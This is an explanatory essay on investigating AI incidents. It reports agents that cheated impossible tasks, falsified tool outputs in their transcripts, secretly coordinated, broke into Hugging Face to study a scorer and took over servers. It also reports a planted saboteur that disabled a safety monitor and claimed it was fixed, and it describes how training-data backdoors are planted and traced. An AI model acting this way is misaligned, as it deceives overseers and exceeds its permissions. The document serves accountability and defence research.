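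The EU's AI Act will make some of these records more common. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their providers to report serious incidents. But it does not yet define anything like attestation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and three outsiders published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research,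 which studies AI safety.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

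Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how that program worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts.

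Wijk and colleagues, who were outside investigators, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They had grey-box access but could not query the research model at all, which even black-box investigators can normally do.

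### Checking one record against another

The message board and the transcripts recorded many of the same events separately. If an agent's message was on the board but no transcript showed anyone writing it, a transcript had to be missing or incomplete.

A check of the evidence changed the investigation by showing that most of the attack was missing from it. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find their authors. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 such messages and traced 25%.

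For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had selected them by searching for the board's address, so the selection no longer depended on anyone's judgment of relevance. Wijk and colleagues sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely author of six more. They conclude that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This is slightly overstated, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share just below 95%, but the new set is clearly an improvement on the earlier one.

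Many transcripts were still incomplete. Some ended early, and others lost recent activity when the agent's working environment reset. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Allowing for these losses, the investigators think they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank saved traces among the more durable kinds of evidence, but these lost material while the agents were still running.

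The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues searched for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 12:00 at step 100 and 12:30 at step 160, they would date step 120 to 12:10.

To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

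Investigators need to know accurately when events happened because a cause has to come before its effect. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified parts of their transcripts before another agent shared a technique for doing so. If so, several agents had the idea independently, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated times may be wrong.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents discussed this as a way to deceive the automated scorer, not human readers. Baggili and Behzadan had predicted in 2019 that criminals would plant false evidence to mislead AI investigations, but at OpenAI the false evidence came from the systems under investigation.

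Investigators could detect the falsifications by comparing an agent's reasoning with what its tools appeared to return, because the agents described their experiments openly and apparently did not try to falsify the reasoning itself. Even so, Wijk and colleagues learned of the successful falsifications only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. If the investigators had stopped then, they would probably have published their findings without knowing that some of the evidence was false.

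Hashes would not have helped, because they can only reveal changes to a stored record, and these results were false before the system recorded them. A better safeguard is a second record that the agent cannot access, such as a log of the commands that actually ran, kept on another machine.

All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests. They cannot rule out subtler ones, but argue that agents capable of perfect forgery would also have left some half-successful attempts. This argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but less reassuring about OpenAI's July 20 copy of the message board. By then agents had gained administrative control of the system that held the board, so they could have altered the board. The investigators consider this unlikely because they saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed.

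OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the 96 falsified transcripts, but both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. OpenAI may instead have meant only changes to existing entries, and Wijk and colleagues never saw those succeed either. OpenAI could resolve this by saying which logs it meant and whether they contain the false outputs.

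### AI agents as investigators

Many single transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This used roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. The agents searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The humans then read selected passages.

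The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

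This weakens their negative findings more than their positive ones. A human can look up a passage Sol quotes in which an agent plans to cheat, but can't look up the passages Sol left out. The findings that agents very rarely tried to deceive humans and that none of them alerted a human to the attack both rely heavily on such searches. The search for the second finding returned ten passages in which an agent supposedly considered alerting a human, and the investigators accept between three and six of them.

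Investigators could measure the problem by planting known examples in the transcripts and counting how many the analyst finds. This would give them the error rate considered under the Daubert test. They could also have another company's model repeat part of the search, which would reduce the risk that a model protects copies of itself.

### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI had white-box access and could look for causes in the model's training. It attributes the incident to several conditions that occurred together:

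- Impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks that OpenAI used, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.
- Persistence. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work.
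- Communication between agents. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and some had learned during training to improvise other channels.
- Rewards for cheating. One agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward.

Wijk and colleagues agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but the two reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, while the outside researchers think most agents cared more about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had Sol classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Sol labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers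 did not check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that wants to study the scorer.

Impossible tasks were clearly a contributing cause, but they are a doubtful root cause. Removing them would leave a model that breaks rules when it gets stuck, and users will always bring it some problems it cannot solve. The rewards for cheating are a more fundamental cause. OpenAI found that the model probed forbidden parts of its environment more often as one of its training runs went on, which one would expect if training had reinforced the habit. Training a similar model without those rewards would be a stronger test, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

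In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Their absence from the July test was probably a contributing cause. But as with GPT-4o's flattery, the tendency may have begun in another layer.

OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept its description of the incident as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Agents were leaving messages for each other during training in May, and in late June they took over the server that held the messages. On June 27, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The server failed on July 4 because of the agents' activity. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the routes it knew about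 and resumed the tests on July 7.

The July attack would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the tests for longer, so under the counterfactual test the decision to resume was as clearly a cause as the impossible tasks were. OpenAI admits that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Nancy Leveson would look for causes at this level of management, but the outsiders could not examine it under their agreement with OpenAI.

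### Who set the terms

OpenAI defined the period under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings.

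OpenAI had also encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible way to contain the model and preserve the weights as evidence, but it prevented the outsiders from testing their explanations by replay. They saw only one transcript from before July 6. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so more evidence about June may survive.

Critics objected that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because the company under investigation could edit the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Some want outsiders to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and think the law should require this after serious incidents.

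Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew they risked discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. But they stand by their conclusions, and they accepted no payment apart from the free credits. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases.

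The reply is fairly convincing about the editing. When the investigators wrote in early drafts that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more, which suggests it wanted more than a favourable report. The reply is less convincing about the complaint over scope. OpenAI added only one of the seven questions, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was yes, but it directed attention to a cause outside the model. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its explanation of how training contributed.

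### METR's proposal

METR had asked for much broader investigations shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. AI companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review those investigations in depth. They would establish what the agents did and why, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause.

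The Hugging Face investigation met only some of METR's conditions:

| What METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
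| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origin in training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, models trained without parts of the data | None |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one. Systematic records would be useful even without a full investigation. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, which lets analysts find patterns across many cases.

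METR's evidence that the problem goes beyond one company is its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which AI agents knowingly acted against what their users wanted. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The catalogue shows that this conduct occurs but not how often, because METR adds incidents as it finds them and nobody has counted the ordinary runs from which they come.

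Closer study also suggests other explanations for some apparent deception. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool but disobeyed when that tool malfunctioned. The violations stopped once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In another test, the model Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to improve a prompt by general means but copied answers into it. It stopped when it had to note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The suggested explanation is poor judgement.

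That explanation is plausible, but these reruns do not prove it. Mythos 5 also usually obeyed an explicit prohibition, although facts about its real target had not stopped it. A model may obey a clearer instruction because it had misunderstood the first one, or because it disregards whatever its users have not stated explicitly. To tell which, investigators have to vary the instructions and the facts separately over many runs of the same model, which they can't do if the company denies them access to it.

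## Tracing a failure to poisoned or manipulated training

Replaying an agent's run can show when a model misbehaves, but not how it learned to. The cause may be in the training data, and occasionally someone has put it there deliberately. An investigator who suspects this has to find a few bad examples among millions, then work out whether they came from an attack or an accident.

### Why poisoning looks like an ordinary data error

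Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the trained model misbehave. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The trained model reads normal stop signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit.

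Anyone who looked through those pictures would notice the wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the pictures but leaves the labels correct. Some of these attacks use no trigger and target a single input that the attacker chose in advance.

Average accuracy hardly changes because the trigger is rare. If one input in 100,000 contains it and the model fails on all of these, accuracy falls by 0.001 percentage points, and a test of 10,000 typical inputs has about a 10% chance of including the trigger. Accidental data errors can produce the same pattern. If one hospital mislabels its scans, a diagnostic model may fail only on scans from that hospital's machine.

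General performance is a poor indicator of poisoning, even when the poison has no trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that if the training objective depends smoothly on the poisoned share *ε*, the damage to performance on clean data is normally proportional to *ε*², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In the paper's experiments with language models, the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Those experiments also used far more poison than a backdoor needs.

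### The 250-document study

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, this means planting 260 million tokens. An attacker may need far less, according to research from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model size tested.

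The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on the standard amount of text for their size, about 20 tokens per weight, and the others on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

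The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each token. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

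In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attacks' success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An investigator therefore can't rule out a data supplier just because it contributed a tiny share of the training data.

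The study doesn't show that 250 documents can sabotage a commercial product. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. The largest model was also small by current standards. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

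Later papers sometimes overlook this gap. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the study as evidence that planted behaviour survives two common kinds of later training that the study did not test. The newer paper examines the more practical question of whether poisoned data on the web can affect what an agent does after all of its later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) deals with an earlier obstacle, the developer's filters, which planted text has to get through before a model can learn from it.

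### From one bad output to the data behind it

The most direct test of a suspect training example is to retrain the model without it and see whether the failure still happens. With a million examples, that would mean training a million models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the answer without retraining:

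*I*(*z*, *z*ₜ) = −∇*L*(*z*ₜ, *θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

- *z* is the training example under suspicion, and *z*ₜ is the case on which the model failed.
- *θ* stands for the model's weights after training.
- *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on one example.
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The raised T turns the list on its side so that the two gradients can be multiplied.
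- *H* is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves. It reflects how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place.

The result, *I*, is the rate at which the loss on the failed case changes as the suspect example gains weight in training. Removing the example from a training set of *n* examples changes that loss by about −*I*/*n*.

Suppose a model predicts the same delivery time for every parcel, the average of its 100 training examples. All 100 deliveries took 20 minutes, but a clerk typed one as 120, so the model predicts 21 minutes. If the loss is half the squared error, a delivery that took 11 minutes has a loss of 50. The gradient is the prediction minus the recorded time, which is 10 for this delivery and −99 for the typing error, and *H*, the second derivative of the training loss, is 1. The influence of the error is −(10 × −99) = 990,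 so removing that one example out of 100 should change the loss by about −990/100 = −9.9. Retraining without it gives a prediction of 20 minutes and a loss of 40.5, a change of −9.5. Removing a correct example would raise the loss by only about 0.1, so the typing error has a far larger effect than any other example.

The formula assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and were still informative for a small neural network. These assumptions don't hold for language models. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would also have a billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

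### Searching for groups of examples

Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on poisoned image classifiers, and they worked badly. On a small dataset, both precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were below 69%. On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics chips.

One reason is that poisoned documents work as a group. If 250 planted documents create a backdoor, removing one leaves 249, which are probably still enough. Each document therefore seems to have almost no influence, although together they caused the failure. The counterfactual test has the same weakness when either of two causes would be sufficient.

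Shan and colleagues therefore searched for groups:

1. Estimate how each training example affects the weights in the model's last layer.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Make the model "unlearn" one cluster, by training it to give every possible answer equal probability on those examples while it keeps its performance on the rest.
4. Check the original failure. If the model is at least as confident in its wrong answer as before, that cluster was innocent, so discard it and divide the remaining examples again.

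The search ends when no more examples can be discarded. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Searches took between about two minutes and three and a half hours. In the main backdoor tests, however, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, about 60,000 times the share used for the largest models in the 250-document study.

The first round can also suggest that a failure was not caused by poison. If unlearning either cluster changes the wrong answer, the method stops and classifies the failure as an ordinary error. It gave no false alarms on 2,500 errors, some caused by deliberately distorted inputs and the others ordinary misclassifications. The test did not include errors caused by a batch of accidentally bad data, which might well form its own cluster and look like poison.

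### Methods for language models

The best recent results come from CodeTracer, which needs no gradients. Gao, Quan and colleagues built it to trace insecure code suggestions back to planted fine-tuning examples (*Beware What You Autocomplete*, 2026). A language model first describes what is unsafe about the suggestion. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model decides which of them do the same unsafe thing.

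In the main tests, an attacker usually hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, while Shan and colleagues' method missed between 17% and 89%. Tracing one bad suggestion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. After Gao and colleagues removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, which is good evidence that those files had caused the behaviour.

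CodeTracer's false alarms are a bigger problem than its reported false-positive rate suggests. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, which the paper rounds to a rate of 0.00. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Accusing the people who wrote those 40 files would be a serious mistake, even though deleting the files would do almost no harm.

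CodeTracer also relies on a resemblance between the bad output and the data behind it, which does not always exist. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming (emergent misalignment). *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) looks for the connection between output and data in gradients instead of text. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, compares the gradient of each training example with the gradients of harmful answers. It leaves out *H* and uses only the last four blocks of the network, so it can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

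They tested the method on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of similar secure code, measuring how often a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one. This happened 86.5% of the time for a model from Mistral but only 60.4% of the time for one from Qwen, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

Even at 86.5%, the method can't reliably pick out a few planted examples. In a dataset with a million clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, a threshold that flags 1% of the clean examples would flag 10,000 of them and catch about 55 of the poisoned ones, assuming the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The method is better suited to narrowing a search or filtering a dataset than to identifying the specific examples responsible.

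Attribution methods often rank the same training examples differently, and approximation is only part of the reason. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ranking also depends on which behaviour investigators measure, how they alter the training example, and how they model the subsequent training. In a small image classifier where these effects could be calculated precisely, the ranking of examples by their effect after a single training step had almost nothing in common with the ranking by their estimated effect after full re-optimisation.

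*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. A developer who could blame a data supplier would have a reason to do this. Investigators can reduce the risk by choosing the method before they see any results, and by retraining without the suspect data where feasible. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that its method agreed well with models retrained from scratch. The method pushes a model slightly towards an output and slightly away from it, then compares the model's loss on the training data after each push.

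### Other evidence of poisoning

After tracing a failure to particular examples, an investigator needs provenance records to find out who supplied them and how they entered the dataset. Shan and colleagues point out that an attacker could break into a server after the developer has filtered the data but before training begins. Comparing hashes of the data taken right after filtering and right before training would expose any change made in between.

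If an earlier version of the model does not have the fault, the data and training changes made since then are the most likely causes. The comparison is stronger if the developer can train a second model that differs only in the suspect data. Schneider and Breitinger also sometimes needed a clean network for comparison.

Investigators can also look for the trigger that activates the backdoor. A blind search is almost hopeless because a three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 200,000 could be any of 8 million billion combinations. Close guesses may give no hint either, since phrases resembling the trigger did not activate the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Neural Cleanse, an older tool for image models, makes the search manageable by assuming that the trigger is small. One attack that evades it uses ordinary glasses as the trigger in a face-recognition system.

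An investigator who starts from a recorded failure has a big advantage, because any trigger must be somewhere in the recorded input. They can find it by bisection, deleting half of the remaining input at a time. If the trigger has several separate parts, deleting any one of them may stop the failure, so the investigator also has to test combinations. The standard form of emergent misalignment has no trigger.

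The fourth source of evidence is the model's internal activity. Research cited by Reddy and colleagues has found internal features resembling a "misaligned persona". The activity of these features predicts emergent misalignment, and changing it changes the model's behaviour. Older detectors look for poisoned examples that form a separate group in the network's activity, but attackers can prevent that separation. In an attack that Shan and colleagues tested, poisoned and clean images could not be told apart by the activity they produced, although they still affected the weights differently.

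### Blind tests with planted saboteurs

The best check on an investigation method is a blind test, in which the organisers know which models have a planted fault but the investigator does not. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Anthropic, using a format from a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal systems. To create three saboteurs, they instructed this model to sabotage Anthropic's work and collected its answers. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained new models on what was left. Two of the saboteurs learned from examples of subtle sabotage, and the third from blatant sabotage. The researchers also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on invented documents about a Claude that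 turns against Anthropic after seeing the company violate safety rules. The set also included two benign models.

An automated agent put each model through about 700 scenarios, producing some 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He judged all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the service was fixed.

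Working alone, the automated agent identified only the blatant saboteur. It almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report and average scores. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An investigator who relies on averages could similarly miss a rare planted behaviour.

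The choice of comparison model also mattered. The benign models behaved more erratically than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made the two subtle saboteurs harder to distinguish from them. Treutlein and colleagues say that average scores would have exposed every saboteur if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released one. But comparing the benign models with the released Sonnet 4.5 might have made them look suspicious too.

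Five models are too few to estimate error rates well. An audit that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would still clear both about 5% of the time. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, Anthropic would have to audit about 300 benign models without a false alarm. The five models also came from the same original model, so they are less varied than five independent cases.

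The saboteurs were easy to catch for other reasons too. Anthropic had not trained them to hide from an audit, and they sometimes sabotaged programming work unrelated to the company. One of them completed the prompt "The next time I'm deployed," with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors", although Bowman had not found this during the test. A model that made its work only slightly worse would be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would contain clear evidence. A model that recognised the audit and behaved well until it was over would also be much harder to catch.

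### Planted data or an accident?

Once an investigator has found the training examples behind a failure, the hardest question is how they got there. Reddy and colleagues note that data that nobody planted can affect a model as if an attacker had designed it. They used SimpleLoRIF to remove the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, a popular public fine-tuning dataset, whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers. An attack that adds a specially chosen string to harmful requests succeeded 37% of the time against a Qwen model fine-tuned on the remaining examples, down from 47.7% with the full dataset. When a language model instead removed the 20% of examples that looked least safe, the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time.

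The removed examples included failed attempts to run programs and arithmetic word problems. They look innocuous, and there is no sign of sabotage. Reddy and colleagues caution that these features may not have caused the harm. Their results show that a tracing method can find data with a harmful effect even when there is no attacker.

The 250-document result is also relevant to accidents. If a few hundred planted documents can teach a model a false association, a few hundred copies of an honest mistake could presumably do the same. Programmers copy insecure code from tutorials, and websites republish each other's errors. OpenAI's goblins probably spread in a similar way, through reused answers.

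Disguised malicious data is stronger evidence of deliberate poisoning than a shared supplier, because accidents rarely produce disguise. Some of the attacks that Gao and colleagues tested rewrite malicious code so that it still works but gets past security scanners, which is hard to explain as a copied mistake. Suppose one in 1,000 harmful data faults is deliberate, and such disguise occurs in half of deliberate cases and one in 10,000 accidents. Finding it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 83%. Suppose also that all the harmful examples come from one supplier in 80% of attacks and 40% of accidents. Finding only a shared supplier raises the probability to 0.2%, because a supplier with a faulty process can leave the same pattern as a malicious supplier.

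Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a failure that the tracing method would attribute to an innocent supplier. They recommend keeping reliable provenance records and having a person check the result before anyone acts on it. CodeTracer has a similar weakness because it assumes that users report failures honestly and that a backdoor caused them.

A developer can remove the bad examples and retrain without knowing whether anyone planted them, but the next steps depend on whether someone did. If the examples got in by accident, the developer should repair the process that let them in and check other data from the same source. If someone planted them, the model may contain more backdoors with different triggers, and methods that start from one observed failure are not designed to find those.

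## Why sabotage is missed and why it is wrongly suspected

An investigator who records sabotage as an accident leaves the saboteur free to try again. The opposite error harms innocent people and usually leaves the real fault in place. Much of the best evidence on both errors comes from cases outside AI, including a backdoor in a compression program, an airliner that exploded in 1996 and a week of American computer outages in November 2026.

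### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Suppose an investigator sums up the warning signs of each failure in one score. The scores of accidents follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of sabotage follow the same curve around an average of 2. Of 100,000 failures, 100 are sabotage, and the company opens a security inquiry whenever the score exceeds a threshold:

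| Threshold | Accidents that prompt an inquiry | Sabotage missed | Sabotage missed with better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 84 | 16 |
| 2 | 2,273 | 50 | 2 |
| 1 | 15,850 | 16 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 34 more acts of sabotage but adds more than 2,100 false suspicions. The last column shows the results if sabotage scores 4 on average, perhaps because the company keeps a reliable log of who changed what. At a threshold of 3, misses then fall from 84 to 16, with no more false suspicions than before.

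The company can also set a lower threshold for copying logs, which harms nobody, than for questioning or accusing employees.

### XZ Utils: half a second

XZ Utils is a free set of compression programs that comes with most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and became a maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer.

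Andres Freund, a database engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while measuring small differences in the speed of a database. He noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. An attempt took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of the library, compared with 0.3 seconds before. Freund also remembered odd messages from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and published a warning on March 29, 2024, before the new versions had reached most stable Linux releases.

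Other engineers had already seen the memory errors and had worked with Jia Tan, the saboteur, to get rid of them. Jia Tan gave a technically plausible explanation, that the errors were false alarms caused by the compiler, and released a version in which they no longer appeared.

The login delay could easily have been treated as an ordinary performance bug. Someone who only wanted fast logins would have gone back to the old version, which would have fixed the delay but left Jia Tan in charge of the next release. Reading the public source code would not have been enough to find the sabotage, because Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in files that looked like test data, and the instruction that activated it was only in the packaged release. A routine comparison of the package with the public code would have shown the difference, even if nobody suspected Jia Tan.

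### How inquiries miss sabotage

Investigators probably miss sabotage most often by stopping at the first bug that could explain the failure. Complex software contains many bugs, so a thorough search often finds one whether or not it caused the failure. Suppose a search finds a bug that could explain the failure in 90% of accidents and 30% of sabotaged systems. Finding one then divides the odds of sabotage by three, so an initial probability of 5% falls to 1.7%. Investigators tend to feel more reassured than that reduction justifies. A better check is whether the bug explains the whole symptom, including its size, its timing and the users it affected. If fixing the bug removes only 0.3 seconds of a 0.5-second delay, something else is causing the rest.

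Restoring service can also destroy evidence. Engineers are right to withdraw a faulty version quickly, but a rollback may overwrite the files investigators need, and a restart clears the computer's memory. Air-crash investigators have an advantage because wreckage survives. They recovered more than 95% of TWA Flight 800, which exploded in 1996, and rebuilt a large part of it. An AI company has to copy the running version, its prompts and its logs before rolling back or restarting the system.

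Report forms add to the problem because they have no question about intent. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template covers what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. The OECD's framework has more specific categories, including overreliance, human error and intentional misuse. But "misuse" most naturally describes a user abusing a working system, so it is a poor fit for an insider who poisons training data or a model that hides what it has done. *Investigation & Corrective Action*, an unofficial guide to the EU rules, lists six kinds of root cause, from data issues to failures of human oversight. Sabotage would have to go under "external factor", even if the saboteur worked for the company.

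Better categories already exist. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies causes by who or what acted, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. Sidhu and colleagues describe another scheme, which marks each label as "known" or "potential". A form that combined the two would let an engineer record a potentially intentional cause without accusing anyone. Many companies would still leave the field blank on their lawyers' advice, but a blank would at least show that nobody had answered the question.

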